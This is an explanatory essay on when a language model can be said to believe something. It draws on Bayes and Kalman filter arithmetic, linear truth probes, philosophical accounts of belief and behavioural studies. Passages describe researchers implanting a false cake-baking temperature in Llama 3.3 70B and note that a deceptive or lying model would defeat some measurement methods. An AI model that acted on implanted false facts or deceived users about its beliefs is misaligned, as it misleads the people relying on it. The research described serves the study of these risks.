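# When a Language Model Can Be Said to Believe Something, by the Standards of State Estimation

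## State estimators, language models and probes

State estimation is the branch of engineering that estimates quantities no instrument can read directly. For example, an air traffic control radar produces noisy returns, and a program infers from them where an aircraft probably is. Such a program is called a state estimator, or filter. It keeps a probability distribution over the hidden quantity and revises it with each measurement. Engineers commonly call this distribution the filter's "belief". Using the word this way does little harm, because everyone involved can write down what it refers to and check it against the aircraft's actual position.

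Researchers who study large language models also speak of belief, but on weaker grounds. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As it processes its input, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. Many researchers try to read these with a probe, a small and usually linear model trained to recover some quantity from the activations. Suppose someone feeds a language model the sentence "The city of Paris is in France", applies a probe for truth, and gets 0.95. Does the language model believe that Paris is in France? If so, does it believe this to degree 0.95, or is 0.95 a fact about the probe?

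People already draw conclusions from such readings. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model really believed them. One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Some of the tests examined behaviour, such as which temperature the model used when it wrote code for a smart oven. Another test used probes, and counted an implanted fact as believed when the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. Filter engineering has a fairly exact account of the conditions a number must meet to be called a belief, and that account starts with how a filter computes its numbers.

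### The Bayes filter

In robotics the definition is short. Thrun et al. (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, define a robot's belief as the posterior over the state of its surroundings, that is, the probability distribution over the hidden state given the evidence so far:

belief(x) = p(the state is now x | all measurements and all actions up to now)

A state estimator's belief is a distribution over every possible state, which matters when the evidence is ambiguous. An earlier survey, *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* (Thrun, 2000), describes a robot called Rhino using sonar to find its place in an office building. Partway along a symmetrical corridor, the readings fitted two locations equally well, so the robot's belief had two peaks. One peak disappeared only when the robot turned into a room. A program that kept a single best guess would have had to pick one location, perhaps the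 wrong one, and would have kept no record of the other.

The Bayes filter computes this posterior in a cycle of two steps. The first is prediction. For each state x the filter adds up, over all the states x′ that might have held a moment ago, the probability of x′ times the probability of getting from x′ to x:

predicted(x) = Σ p(x | action, x′) · belief(x′)

The second step is the update. The filter multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of the new measurement if x were the true state, then rescales everything so that the total is 1:

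new belief(x) = η · p(measurement | x) · predicted(x)

where η is the rescaling constant. The new belief goes into the next prediction, and the old measurements can go in the bin. That economy depends on the Markov assumption, which holds that once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a forecast of the future. Real surroundings break the assumption all the time (people walk in front of the sensors, the map has errors in it), though Thrun et al. report that Bayes filters put up with this surprisingly well.

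Thrun et al. give a worked example with two states. A robot looks at a door through a camera and starts with probability 0.5 that the door is open. The camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed. The first report is "open". Nothing has moved, so the prediction step leaves the probability at 0.5, and the update gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for closed. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The robot then pushes the door. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open, so the predicted probability that the door is open is 1 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. A second report of "open" raises it to about 0.983. Thrun et al. warn against treating even this as certainty, since the remaining 0.017 probability that the door is closed should weigh in any decision where a collision would be serious.

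At one point the robot also has a value of 0.95, which its program computes from a starting probability, one camera report and one push. If pushes worked only half the time, the value would be 0.875. We can call 0.95 the robot's belief about the door without further argument, because the program computes it as the probability that the door is open and uses it as that probability in the next step.

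### The Kalman filter for one quantity

A position along a line can take any value, so a filter needs a compact way to represent a distribution over all of them. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced the filter that engineers have used most for this. It is a special case of the cycle above in which, as Thrun puts it, Gaussians (bell curves) represent the beliefs. A bell curve is defined by two numbers, the mean and the variance. The mean is the filter's estimate of the position, and the square root of the variance is its estimate of the typical error. With several quantities, the variance becomes a table of numbers, the covariance, which also records how errors in one quantity are related to errors in another. This lets a filter estimate quantities it never measures. In the lecture notes *Estimation II*, Reid (2001) tracks a vehicle from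 position readings alone and uses the covariance between position and velocity to estimate its velocity too.

For one quantity the formulas are simple enough to run by hand. A course page from the US Air Force Academy's electrical engineers, USAFA ECE's *Block 4 — Scalar Kalman Filter*, sets them out much as follows. Let m be the predicted mean, P the predicted variance, z the new measurement and R the variance of the measurement's noise. Then

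innovation = z − m

gain K = P / (P + R)

new mean = m + K × (z − m)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

The innovation is the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction of it. The gain, always between 0 and 1, is the weight the filter gives that difference when it updates its estimate. The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement, the closer the gain is to 1 and the further the estimate moves toward the measurement. Between measurements, the filter runs a prediction step. If the quantity should stay roughly constant, this step leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance by Q, the process noise, which accounts for possible changes that the filter's equations leave out.

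For example, an estimator starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Its instrument has a noise variance of 1, and the process noise is 0.2. The instrument reads 3 and, a little later, 2.

| Step | Innovation | Gain | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 4 |
| Measurement of 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Time passes | – | – | 2.4 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
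| Measurement of 2 | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 2.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |

Both measurements come from the same instrument and are equally accurate, but the filter gives the first a weight of 0.8 and the second only 0.5 because its estimate was much less certain before the first reading than before the second. The arithmetic is simpler in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) describes a filter's belief as a mean paired with a precision. In an update the precisions add, so 0.25 from the starting estimate plus 1 from the instrument makes 1.25, and the new variance is 1/1.25, the 0.8 in the table.

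The variance column doesn't depend on the measurements. If the second reading had been 50 instead of 2, the mean would have jumped to 26.2, but the variance would still have been 0.5. A plain Kalman filter like this one gets its confidence entirely from P, Q and R, and an engineer chose Q, R and the starting value of P beforehand. USAFA ECE warns that a filter becomes overconfident and ignores real measurements if Q is too small, and follows the noise if Q is too large. So the variance may be wrong, and the filter's own arithmetic will not correct it. The innovations can reveal the error, however. Before the second measurement, the filter's numbers imply that the innovation should have variance P + R = 2, which means a typical size of about 1.4. If the reading is 50, the innovation is 47.6, more than thirty times that size, and something in the set-up must be wrong.

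### What a language model computes

A language model has no line of code for a variance and no Q or R to tune. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" might start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The vectors for each token at each layer are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that probing researchers often use, has 32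 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

The model uses the last layer's vector for the last token to compute a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program writes a longer text by picking a likely token, appending it to the prompt and running the model again.

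These probabilities are about words, so we can't yet call them the model's beliefs, even though they form a proper distribution and the model revises them with every new token. "Louisiana" might get a high probability because New Orleans is in Louisiana, or because the words often appear together. In a story whose narrator is bad at geography, that probability ought to fall, even though New Orleans is still in Louisiana. The door robot's 0.95 was about the door. The corresponding number for a language model would have to be about some hidden quantity behind the text, such as whether a statement is true, and no part of the standard output is labeled as that number.

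The transformer's design also doesn't require a running summary of the evidence, if one exists, to be in any particular place. Older language models, the recurrent networks, read a text one word at a time and kept a single vector that they overwrote at each step, much as a filter does. The transformer, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as the basis of all modern large language models, has no such vector. It keeps activations for all the earlier tokens, and attention can draw on any of them.

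*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) describes a language-model layer deliberately designed to work as a Kalman filter, with features of the tokens as the measurements. "Noise" here covers uncertainty and whatever the equations leave out, without implying that language is random. That is also the sensible way to read the word when the measurements are sentences rather than radar returns. Researchers can point to the mean and variance in such a layer because its designers put them there. Nobody designed an ordinary transformer to have either, but training may have produced something that does the same job. Researchers would then have to find it, usually with a probe.

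### Training a probe

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who trained simple classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks to predict what was in the picture. Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on the activations of language models to predict whether a statement was true. The method has changed little since, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a clear version of it in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

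They start with a set of statements of known truth value, such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label of 1 for true or 0 for false. They run each statement through the language model and save the activation at one layer for the final token, here the full stop, because attention only looks backwards and the last position is the one that can have gathered information from the whole sentence. They subtract the average activation of the training set from each. Then they fit a list of weights w, one per number in the activation, so that

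p(label is 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Here h is the activation with the average removed, and w·h means multiplying each of its numbers by its weight and adding up. The language model itself does not change at any point. Researchers call w the truth direction: the further an activation lies along it, the closer the readout is to 1.

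There are other ways to find a direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe, each trained on 80 per cent of the statements and tested on the other 20. The simplest is the mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Whatever the method, the probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true.

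By the formula above, a readout of 0.95 means that w·h is about 2.94, the natural logarithm of the odds, 19 to 1. The door robot's 0.95 corresponds to the same odds, and the Bayes filter updates log-odds by simple addition. Each report of "open" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, which adds about 1.1 to their logarithm. So a probe's score is at least in the right units. A model that kept a running total of evidence for and against a statement could store it along a single direction, and a linear probe would be well suited to reading it.

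The score still comes from fitting the probe to labels that the researchers supplied. If the fit is good, a score of 0.95 means that among statements like those in the training set, with activations like this one, about 95 in 100 were labeled "true". The score therefore measures what someone can infer from the activation, and it would be just as accurate if the language model didn't use the direction.

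The size of a probe's readout depends partly on choices made in training. A probe has a weight for each of an activation's thousands of entries, but its training set may be small. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false multiple-choice items. With so many more weights than examples, some direction will almost always separate the true items from the false ones perfectly. The fitting procedure can then keep improving its score indefinitely by making the weights larger, which pushes every readout towards 0 or 1. Researchers prevent this by penalising large weights or stopping training early. A different penalty might change a readout of 0.95 to 0.8 or 0.999 for the same activation.

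The usual test of a probe would not detect this. Poulis and colleagues score theirs by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the readouts, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, even though a statement that scored 0.95 now scores 0.475.

### Three requirements

What would the probe's 0.95 need in order to stand beside the robot's? Estimation theory suggests three requirements.

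*A tracked posterior.* The readout must track the probability of a specific hidden quantity, given the evidence so far, as more evidence comes in.

*A calibrated variance.* The uncertainty that goes with the estimate must match the errors the estimate actually makes.

*Coherent updating.* Each new piece of evidence must move the readout in the direction and by the amount that Bayes' rule gives, based on the earlier estimate and how reliable the evidence is.

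When the hidden quantity is whether a statement is true, the second requirement becomes ordinary calibration, meaning that 95 per cent of the statements given a probability of 0.95 should turn out true. The variance doesn't need a separate check, because a yes-or-no quantity with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p is 0.95. For continuous quantities, engineers use the statistics NEES and NIS, which compare squared errors with the variances a filter reports. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) uses them to tune filters.

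A single reading of 0.95 can neither meet nor fail these requirements, because calibration is a property of a set of readings, and tracking and updating show only when the evidence changes. The requirements also leave out things that philosophers care about. Herrmann and Levinstein, for instance, ask for accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

A system can fail a requirement and still have a belief. An engineer who finds that a Kalman filter's variance is ten times too small calls the filter overconfident and adjusts Q or R, but wouldn't conclude that it had no estimate of the aircraft's position. Thrun et al. point out that, outside a few special cases, robots have to approximate their beliefs, and approximations can be poor. With a filter, the engineer knows which variable is wrong. A probe's failed readout is harder to diagnose, because the language model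 may have a bad estimate, the probe may have picked up something that only correlated with truth in its training set, or the model may have no estimate to read.

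## What a state must do to count as a belief

To tell a bad estimate from a missing one, we need an account of what makes a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein offer a detailed one for language models. They suppose that someone has found a pattern in a model's activations and a probe that decodes it, and ask what else would have to be true before we should call the pattern belief-like. They propose four standards, each of which a pattern can meet to varying degrees.

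### The four standards

To meet the accuracy standard, a probe's readouts should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. People attribute beliefs to one another partly because true beliefs explain success: someone who catches her train probably had a true belief about when it left. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false and it performed just as well, attributing them would explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since whoever controls a model's training text could cause it to make reasonable mistakes, but truth is easier to check. Even so, researchers can check truth only on settled questions, where true answers also tend to have many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners think. A probe that detected one of those properties instead of truth would score just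 as well.

The readouts should be *coherent*. If the readout for "Paris is in France" is 0.95, the readout for "Paris is not in France" should be about 0.05, and adding "and Proust was a French author" to the first sentence should never raise its readout. Rewordings such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same number. Formal theories of rational belief require coherence. Without it, the model's view would be unclear, and a readout that changes with the wording is a poor measurement. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readouts for "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. Coherence is a weak standard on its own, however, because a readout that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "this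 is true".

Under the uniformity standard, one way of decoding beliefs should work for cities, numbers and job applicants alike. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is there for our benefit. We want to read a model's beliefs on questions we can't already answer, and a probe that works only on geography doesn't help with job applicants. They allow that a model with a separate way of tracking truth for each subject would have beliefs in some sense.

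*Use.* The model must use the pattern as a belief when it works out what to write. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the pattern as a belief. This standard comes from everyday psychology and decision theory, which treat belief as a guide to action. It is hard to test in general because how a model acts on a belief also depends on its goals. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would use them quite differently.

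### Change over time, and calibration

All four standards describe a state at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this and mention conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for change, under which your new credence in anything after learning E should be your old credence in it given E. They decline to add a standard for change over time because philosophers agree less about norms across time than about norms at a time, and because at the time of writing, in 2024, nobody had good methods for comparing a model's probed beliefs before and after it learned something.

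The omission matters because no test at a single moment can detect an update in the wrong direction. Suppose a language model reads two reports of "open" in its prompt from the robot's camera in the door example, each of which triples the odds on "open". A probe gives "the door is open" a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.2 after one report and 0.9 after two, and it always gives "the door is closed" the remainder. The readouts are coherent at every moment, and the last is correct, since a Bayes filter would go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. But the first report lowered the readout when it should have raised it.

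Herrmann and Levinstein address calibration only in a footnote, where they suggest including claims that no model could reasonably be sure of, such as one about the number of stars, to add "a kind of calibration requirement". This would test whether readouts stay near 0.5 when the model can't know the answer, but not whether claims at 0.95 are true 95 times in 100.

Their accuracy standard partly addresses this. If a model has degrees of belief, they want a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating her real probability. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. But such scores combine calibration with knowledge. Suppose half of 100 statements are true. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement is perfectly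 calibrated and has an average score of 0.25. Another probe gives 0.99 or 0.01 to each statement and is on the right side 90 times. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098, which is much better, even though it is wrong ten times as often as its stated probabilities imply.

### The case for estimation standards

Engineers have tests for exactly these two things. The case for borrowing them has four premises.

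1. A belief is a state that tracks some part of the world and guides action.
2. A filter's posterior is such a state.
3. Engineers' tests of a filter's stated uncertainty and of its updating show how well the posterior does its job.
4. Probes can supply a state inside a language model to which researchers can apply the same tests.

If all of this is right, the tests would show how well something inside a language model functions as a belief. It would not follow that passing readouts are either necessary or sufficient for the model to believe something.

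### Is a Kalman filter a believer?

Many philosophers would accept something like the definition of belief as tracking and guiding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Fred Dretske's version, in which an organism represents a fact when part of it is in a state that it has the function of entering only if that fact holds. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north also points downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnet swims away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to it. The magnet tracks something and guides the bacterium, but Dretske denied that these bacteria have beliefs. He thought a believer needs an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning.

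A Kalman filter raises much the same problem as the bacteria. Given the right noise variances and an aircraft that moves as its equations assume, it can pass every test an engineer has, and its posterior may steer a radar dish. Few people would say it believes anything about the aircraft. It has one subject, it cannot combine the aircraft's position with any other fact to reach a conclusion, and an engineer chose its settings. So belief must require more than passing the tests, tracking something and guiding action.

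It's less clear that this counts against language models. The filter mostly lacks breadth, which a language model has plenty of. The same model can put New Orleans in Louisiana in a quiz answer, a travel plan or a short story. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief helps clarify this difference. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply physics, as when we predict a diver's path to the water. We can rely on design, as when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Or we can attribute beliefs and desires and assume rational action, as when we predict that someone who has heard a hurricane warning will board up her windows. For Dennett, a system has beliefs when its behaviour is hard to predict in the first two ways but shows a pattern once we attribute beliefs to it.

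A Kalman filter fails that test badly because anyone with its equations can compute its next estimate by hand, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for a large language model. Dennett granted that a good enough chess program would have beliefs on his view. Many people find that hard to accept, but even someone who doesn't go that far can see why the filter is a poor guide to the language model. If a broad system passed the engineers' tests, and nobody could predict it without attributing beliefs to it, the Kalman filter would be a weak objection to saying that it has beliefs. Dretske thought that exactly how rich a system must be before we speak of belief was largely a matter of terminology.

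Credence also differs from plain belief, and a filter's posterior is a set of credences. Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets. Your credence that it will lose is 0.9999, yet you might decline to say that you believe it will lose. You believe without hesitation that your son is at school, though your credence in that is probably lower, since children sometimes skip school. If this is a sensible way to talk, no cut-off on a probe's readout separates what a model believes from what it doesn't. Estimation standards concern how confident a model is, so someone could accept all their results and still wonder whether a credence of 0.95 amounts to belief.

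### Having a belief and having a good one

People have beliefs even though they are overconfident and change their answers when someone rewords a question. So a state may be a belief even if it fails the tests, which set a standard that beliefs ought to meet.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between the irrational and the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her. No norm of belief applies to a toaster, so it is arational and deserves no credit for containing no contradictions.

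Their argument for the norms of probability shows how this works. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Her total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would have been 0.50 either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and score better whatever happens. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has reason to obey those laws. But the proof assumes that the person has credences. It shows that 0.6 and 0.6 are worse than others she could have had, and gives no reason to think she has none.

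Filters can also be overconfident. Suppose an engineer sets the process noise to zero and uses a filter to track a stationary target for 1,000 readings, each with a noise variance of 1. The filter's variance falls to about 0.001. Then the target jumps 50 units. The next reading moves the estimate by only about 0.05, and the filter's calculated typical error is about 0.03, but its actual error is nearly 50. The filter is badly calibrated, but it still has an estimate, and if it controls a radar dish, the dish will point at the estimated position. By the same standard, we shouldn't deny that a language model has a belief just because its errors are larger than its stated uncertainty.

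Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, makes the strongest challenge to separating the conditions for belief from its norms, because she derives a condition from a norm. If you believe something and have strong evidence against it, with nothing to undercut that evidence, you ought to revise your belief. You ought to do something only if you can. So if a state is a belief, you must be able to revise it in response to such evidence, using psychological abilities you already have. A state you cannot revise this way is not a belief, but perhaps a supposition or a pretence. Helton requires only the ability to revise, so people who rarely change their minds can still have beliefs.

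Helton writes about people, but we can apply her condition to the filter. After another 1,000 readings at the new position, the estimate would have moved about halfway there, so the filter can revise its estimate, though very slowly. If its variance were exactly zero, its gain would also be zero and no measurement could ever move the estimate, so by Helton's standard it would not be a belief. Applied to calibration, the same argument would show at most that a believer must be able to become calibrated, even if it is badly calibrated now. Helton also warns against turning every norm into a condition on belief. She rejects a parallel argument about how people form beliefs because it might imply that humans have hardly any.

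Each requirement has a weak form, which a state plausibly must meet to count as a belief, and a strong form, which only a good belief meets.

| | To be a belief at all | To be a good belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Across many cases, the state varies with the facts to some extent | The state matches the posterior given the evidence so far |
| Uncertainty | Perhaps nothing | Confidence matches the rate of error |
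| Updating | Strong contrary evidence can change it | Evidence changes it by the amount that Bayes' rule gives |
| Use | It affects what the system does, in the way a belief would | The system does what is best given it |

The requirements in the middle column are open to dispute. The philosopher Donald Davidson would have added coherence, since he held that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if they are largely coherent. Almost everything that engineers measure precisely is in the right-hand column, and a language model that did badly there might have poor beliefs. To show that a particular state isn't a belief at all, someone would have to show that it fails a requirement in the middle column, for instance because evidence never changes it or because the model doesn't use it.

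### Does a probe find a belief?

The premise about probes needs weakening, because activations can carry information without containing a belief. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, you can learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about the animals.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a good test case. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model might be keeping track of the board, or its activations might just record the moves while the probe, which was trained on real boards, learned to work out the position from them. To decide between these explanations, researchers edit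 the activations and see whether the model's next moves change accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they think the evidence is inconclusive on whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

Even a representation that the model uses might not be the right kind to count as a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, observe that a probe could predict truth better than chance by reading a model's desires, if the model happened to want true things to be the case. That seems far-fetched as psychology, but it shows that a correlation with truth isn't enough to identify a belief. They add that a belief-like state might not come in degrees. A model could tag statements as true or false without recording how sure it was,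 in which case a readout of 0.95 would measure the probe's uncertainty about the tag. So probes can supply candidates for the engineers' tests, but whether the model uses those candidates is a separate question.

### Looking at behaviour instead

Some philosophers would reject this approach and define belief in terms of dispositions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that to believe something is to fit the relevant cluster of dispositions well enough. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary, so a stingy host may keep quiet about the beer and still believe it's there.

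Schwitzgebel's account allows for in-between cases, in which it's not quite right to say that someone believes a thing and not quite right to deny it. Language models may well provide some. Suppose a model trained on a false baking temperature wrote it into the code for a smart oven but gave the true one to a user who asked directly. On Schwitzgebel's account, we can describe what the model does in each situation without deciding whether it believes the false temperature. It is harder to tell whether a model feels surprise. Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern that makes up a belief, and no probe or behavioural test measures it directly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrower accounts that leave experience out. On Robert Stalnaker's, for example, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs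 were true.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that theories of belief as stored representation commit us to a cartoon picture of the mind. One of his objections concerns tacit belief. You believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, but surely you don't store each of these beliefs separately. Probing a language model avoids part of this problem, because the researcher presents a sentence and reads what the model computes in response. However, this measures something closer to a judgement made on the spot than a standing belief, and it might miss what the model would rely on when nobody has raised the subject.

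Herrmann and Levinstein had a practical reason to look for beliefs in a model's internal states. You can find out which of two things a person thinks is likelier by letting her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would want to. They thought a model's behaviour gave too little evidence for attributing stable beliefs to it, whereas researchers can inspect and alter every activation.

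Smolin and Wilder have since shown in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) that behaviour can provide a good deal of evidence. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has a secret role), and social science experiments with an outcome to predict. For each case they prompted a model 16 times, sometimes asking how likely something was and sometimes asking for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others.

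For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. Checking these predictions is close to a direct test of Dennett's idea, and the highly capable models pass it. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

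Smolin and Wilder's score measures how well a model's answers fit each other, so a model that was consistently wrong about every patient could still do well. We should expect this if accuracy and calibration are norms, which a belief can fail to meet. The weaker models also often behaved as though they had a degree of belief on some scale of their own. Smolin and Wilder offered them equivalent choices in different forms. For example, acting whenever the probability exceeds one third amounts to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one. These models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. A state like that might track the world and guide decisions without being a probability, like a thermometer with no markings. A researcher would have to fit a scale to it before testing its calibration, and a bad result might then be due to the scale.

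In a further experiment, two models wrote out some reasoning about a case before giving a probability, and did this several times. About half the variation in the answers for a given case was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had written. So it's not obvious whether the belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. This question doesn't arise for an ordinary Kalman filter, because it always computes the same posterior from the same measurements.

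### The objection from next-token prediction

Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, raises a more basic doubt about language models. He argues that a bare language model knows nothing because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we ended up with true beliefs about many things because those beliefs helped. A system trained to predict text might likewise come to track the truth because that makes prediction easier. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also argues that beliefs could emerge as a by-product of minimising a loss.

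The reply shows that training on prediction doesn't rule out beliefs, but showing that a given model has any would take further evidence. The reply also doesn't address the worry, for which Herrmann and Levinstein cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, among others, that a system that has only processed text may be unable to connect its words to things in the world. One proposal is that a model's words refer to things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this could be true of a model with no mental states, and finds no strong evidence that models have the kind of "aboutness" we attribute to minds.

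Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model represents the world, and ask what would make those representations beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas you can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake. They argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are correct when they help predict the text, so a simple but false picture of the world would be correct if it did this best. They conclude that a merely pre-trained model has no beliefs and that norms of coherence don't apply to it. If human raters reward truthful answers in later training, truth becomes part of what the model's states are for, and the states may become beliefs.

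This argument seems to prove too much. If the process that shaped a state sets the standard for it, then human beliefs should be judged by whether they help us reproduce, and a false belief that helped you have children would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues could say that tracking the truth became a function of human beliefs because it was useful to our ancestors. But tracking the truth may also have become a function of some states in a pre-trained model because it was useful for predicting text. They acknowledge that it is still unclear what makes truth the standard for a state, and that raters reward what they think is true.

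Their distinction is useful whenever a model contradicts itself, because its training text was full of contradictions. An inconsistent readout might come from a model that aims at truth and fails, or from one that has learned to predict inconsistent text accurately. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models from scratch on text whose consistency they control.

### Where the numbers come from

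Even if a language model has credences, researchers still need a way to measure them. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who report a model's confidence mean it literally, that models plausibly have such confidence but this is unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring it may be unreliable even if it exists. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, but a model could give well-calibrated answers by imitating a well-calibrated person. They can ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but the count depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.75 and "False" 0.25 at temperature 1 gives them 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at temperature 2.

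A probe avoids that problem because it reads activations before the temperature setting has any effect. But the size of its readout depends on the penalty its trainer chose, which is also arbitrary.

Researchers can also read a model's credences from its output probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and divide the probability of a yes by the probability of a yes or a no, counting "yeah", "indeed" and so on as yeses. If the yeses get a total probability of 0.6, the noes 0.1 and "probably" 0.2, the model's credence is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Keeling and Street consider nearly the same formula and reject it, because "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim and nobody knows how to include it. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such hedges on purpose, because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its credence. That test would make little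 sense if the hedges helped determine the credence.

That answer about hedges seems reasonable. Keeling and Street also object that rewording the question changes the number. One could reply that a credence that depends on the wording is incoherent but still a credence, just as an incoherent person still has beliefs, though this would become hard to maintain if the number varied too much. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their method can't work for a model that lies, which is a reason to want to measure the model's internal states.

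The last difficulty is with evidence. A Bayes filter needs a list of possible states and the probability of each measurement in each state, and language comes with neither. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of Bayesian updating don't yet apply to language models, because nobody has made sense of what would count as evidence for one. People get evidence by perceiving things or being told them, and a language model by itself perceives nothing. This view is arguably too strict, because a user who tells a model something in a prompt seems to be giving it testimony. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on the contents of a prompt.

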